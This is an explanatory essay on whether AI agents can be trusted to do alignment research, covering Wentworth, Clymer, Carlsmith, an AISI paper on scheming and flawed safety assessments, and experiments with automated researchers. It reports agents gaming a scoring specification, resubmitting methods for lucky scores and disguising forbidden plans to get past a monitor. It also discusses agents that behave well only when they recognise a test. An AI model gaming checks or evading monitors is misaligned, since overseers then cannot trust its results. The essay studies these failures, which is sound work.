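In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer. But a prediction about text doesn't show whether the plan is good. Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler. Better software interfaces could prevent some of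 them, but only if the designer already knows which mistakes to prevent. He mainly advised people to study the alignment of smarter-than-human AI themselves, since even partial knowledge makes them more likely to catch an error.

Jonathan Paulson objected that this proves too much. No single person could design an iPhone or an airliner, yet companies produce both by delegating work that their managers couldn't do. Wentworth replied that delegation mostly works when the client could have done each piece, when the product is standardised, or when other experts can spot bad work. His example was his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid for a custom app that turned out to be a mess. Another reader pointed out that the uncle could see the app was slow and buggy without knowing how to code. Wentworth agreed, but said the uncle would have needed to know how to code to pick a competent developer.

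A reader called DirectedEvolution suggested that a non-expert can commission almost anything if success is easy to verify. President Kennedy didn't need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. Louis XV couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because nobody then had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. DirectedEvolution accepted that alignment currently has no such test.

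### Garbage in, garbage out

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Joshua Clymer, 2025) summarises the objections of Wentworth and Yudkowsky as "garbage-in, garbage-out": if people train an AI to do research that they can't do themselves, it will repeat their mistaken opinions back to them. These people only have to grade the research, but that may not be much easier than doing it. In 2021, for example, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated at length how suddenly AI would advance, and many readers couldn't tell who was right.

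Clymer proposes grading how an agent investigates a question, such as whether it updates its views on the evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. The judges only need to recognise good steps towards the right conclusion, without knowing what it is. Developers would choose questions on which the judges have no strong views, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, so that the judges' opinions don't influence the grading. Developers could also train several agents under slightly different conditions and have them debate.

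Developers would then test the agents on material missing from their training data. An agent trained only on material up to 2020 could try to forecast later events and rediscover later results in major research fields. Forecasts can be checked against what happened, but the "key results" in alignment research since 2020 are largely the ones that researchers in the field admired. Rediscovering them would show that an agent was as good as the field, but not that the field was right. That may be enough for Clymer, who only asks that agents reach better conclusions than people would without them.

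Clymer concedes that the method fails if the agents are badly misaligned at the start, or become so as their work becomes too hard for humans to check. An agent whose real goal is human approval would appear to seek the truth for as long as people could check its work. A critic added that the AI "slop" people complain about includes work that is subtly wrong and hard to distinguish from good work. Clymer replied that agents trained to look for subtle errors will find them to the extent that people can identify such errors. The objection still holds for errors that no judge recognises, unless the agents' habits carry over to those cases.

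Another participant distinguished speeding up research from deferring to AI, and suggested that agents that could carry out week-long machine-learning tasks but had no interesting ideas might still make safety work five to ten times faster. A sceptic answered that nearly all the work would then have to consist of such tasks. If agents do a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times faster, so agents must do 80% of it for a fivefold gain and 90% for a tenfold gain. If half of the work is having ideas and judging results, agents that do only the other half can at most double the pace.

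### Experiment, proof and thinking

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can check it.

| How people check the work | Example from alignment research | People's record at judging such work |
|---|---|---|
| A number improves | Reducing how often a model flatters its users | Strong |
| Experiment | Testing whether a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves elsewhere | Good |
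| Formal proof | Checking the mathematics behind a safety claim | Good |
| Thinking and arguing | Judging a strategy for a superintelligence that nobody has built | Weak |

Carlsmith calls the last kind conceptual research. The label depends on how people can check the work, not on how much thinking went into it. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check it by measurement and mathematics. The category includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where people have long disagreed about the same questions.

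He argues for automating the experimental work first. Experiments on AI models run at computer speed, and researchers can inspect a model's internals far more easily than a neuroscientist can inspect a brain. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve similar problems of evaluation in fields such as biology. Automated experimenters could then run huge numbers of studies on how to judge the conceptual work. Carlsmith suggests several:

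- Give physicists who don't know string theory an AI that does, and see which methods of questioning it let them reproduce recent results that the AI has never seen.
- Hide subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, and see whether readers who missed them can find them with an AI's help.
- Train an AI on problems at the easiest of three levels and test it at the middle level, where people can still check the answers. The result is evidence about the hardest level, where they can't.

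People can also judge work by how it came about. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unable to invent so much detail. The detail would prove nothing if the suspect were a superintelligence that could easily invent it. Reviewers similarly assume that a human colleague was trying to get the answer right, and they have less reason to assume this of an AI.

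Carlsmith acknowledges that the third proposal fails if an AI recognises the easier problems as a test and behaves well only on those. He also accepts that a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual even if every study behind it is an experiment, because somebody still has to decide what the studies together show.

### How a safety assessment can go wrong

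In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute concentrate on that last step. They imagine each generation of AI agents helping people to assess the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, people deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be disastrously wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't sabotaging it.

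Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about the next AI agent. Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by agents to be harder to catch.

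Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the errors that people notice. Suppose a body of research contains 80 careless errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the careless errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they miss 26 of the 100. If training then removes each kind of error from future work in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 8 careless errors and 18 subtle ones remain. The research has fewer errors, but reviewers now miss about 17 of the remaining 26, or nearly two-thirds. If training also rewards a persuasive style, the number of subtle errors may rise.

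Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Reviewers may rush because there is so much automated research to check. Eventually a safety argument might depend on concepts that people can't follow, and reviewers could then approve it only by trusting whoever produced it.

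Even if every study is correct, people can combine the studies incorrectly. Suppose they start out thinking that the next agent is 50% likely to be scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, a risk of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is still a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and the results mean nothing. If it is wrong, the risk is still 50%, so the overall risk is about 5%. Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely change it. Agents that share their training are likely to share assumptions too, some of which nobody will have written down.

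In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the luminiferous aether. They abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and the long delay did little harm. But if an overoptimistic safety assessment leads people to deploy a dangerous system, the first sign of the mistake may be the harm the system does, which may be irreversible.

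This argument is strong for systems powerful enough to cause irreversible harm. It is weaker for present systems, because people can usually recover from their mistakes and, according to Bowkis and colleagues, their misalignment is often easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues worry that methods tested on present models may stop working on more capable ones. But they haven't measured how many errors get past reviewers, so their comparison with human research is still a prediction.

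They consider two main remedies. The first is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill generalising to tasks they can't check. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the training may teach the wrong thing. To confirm that the skill had generalised, people would need either a reliable theory of generalisation or a way to judge the harder task.

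The second remedy is scalable oversight, which breaks a difficult judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AIs argue until a person only has to judge one disputed step. Experts will still disagree about some of those steps. Existing methods also have no satisfactory way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated, as in the example of the ten papers.

Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose research on the remedies. Non-experts could test oversight methods on questions that an expert can settle. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another searches for them. An agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies. If a second agent could predict the conclusions of the whole body of research from those studies alone, people would have much less to read and fewer correlations to account for.

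### Ten failures with a score

An experiment by Anthropic researchers and their collaborators shows that delegation can work well when people can score the result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents beat human researchers on one well-specified problem, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended the approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (in which a user disguises a harmful request to get a model to comply).

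Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent repeated the following steps for up to 48 hours:

1. It read a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents, then chose a training method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
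4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result went to a forum that all five agents could read.

The score combined three to five benchmarks for the failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed. A method that raised a score from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. They took the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls sharply if a method closes little of the gap on any one benchmark. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is 20%. They also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

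For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all comparisons using Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When agents trained against a single benchmark instead, the improvement didn't generalise. The theorem about omitted attributes gives a reason to expect this, since a single benchmark leaves out more of what people want than several do.

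Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each human idea got only one attempt and couldn't be revised after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the highest scorer of roughly 150. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, normally distributed noise would put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above that method's true score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a separate test, giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

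In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The best result scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result needs more caution than the main ones because the agent was trying to improve its Petri score, so the audit was not an independent test.

In all these experiments, people had already decided which failures mattered and what would count as reducing them, and had built or selected the benchmarks. That part of the work is the hardest to judge. The agents then had to find a training method that improved a number, which is the kind of research that Carlsmith ranks as easiest to check. The experiments don't show whether the gains would survive extensive further training, or whether the methods damaged abilities that nobody measured. Agents also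 can't work this way on failures that nobody has discovered, because there are no benchmarks for them. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the results better.

The agents also occasionally gamed the specification. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the methods reported in the paper came from these attempts. However, Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on each suspected case, so the count would miss any cheating that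 this model tends to overlook.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions that had no score to improve. These were the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data that differ from what it has seen before. The agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question, and powerful computers for experiments. Researchers from the original teams then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

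The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Yet the graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents' initial ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small tests on data they had made up or picked by hand. One agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches in the first 14 hours. When all six failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a conclusion its grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their model budgets, and both papers exceeded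 the conference's page limit, which the agents had been told to respect.

The agents could also request reviews from other AI systems. Across fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to run a better experiment or start over. They also gave too much weight to one lenient outside reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

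Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them and reported their negative results. They failed because they judged poorly what the evidence established and when to try something else. The instructions set out the format, budget and schedule, but no list of rules could have specified which result would be worth publishing.

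Two papers are a very small sample. The graders were co-authors of the study, they had answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The researchers disclosed these biases and released much of the underlying material so others could judge it. When they repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, it used a real dataset but ran into most of the same problems. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

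### Is judging easier than producing?

One reply to Wentworth's essay argued for delegation on the grounds that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. This is clearly true of much engineering, since a person who couldn't have repaired a faulty computing environment can still see that the experiment now runs. It is also usually true of proofs, although someone still has to decide whether the theorem says anything useful about a real system. It was true of the ten alignment failures too, once people had built the benchmarks.

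The evidence is less clear for research as a whole. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the AI reviewers may have been better at judging research than the agents were at producing it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected nearly everything would have looked just as discerning. A better test would be to give the same reviewers the human teams' papers without saying who wrote them.

Human reviewers are also an inconsistent standard. NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Surgeons scoring the same videos of gallbladder operations disagreed similarly. Experts can often recognise very poor work, but they are much less reliable at choosing between two competent papers. The persuasive errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues would be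 in papers that look competent.

If an agent reports that a safety argument overlooks some danger, people can check the report by examining that danger. They have nothing specific to examine if the agent reports that nothing is missing. A safety assessment ultimately has to conclude that nothing is missing, so agents are more useful for finding faults in the assessment than for certifying that it has none.

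The graders in the NeurIPS experiment could judge the agents' papers well because they had spent months on the same questions. This supports Wentworth's advice that people should develop expertise before they delegate. The need for expertise also limits how much work delegation saves, since people who stop doing the research may gradually lose the ability to judge it.
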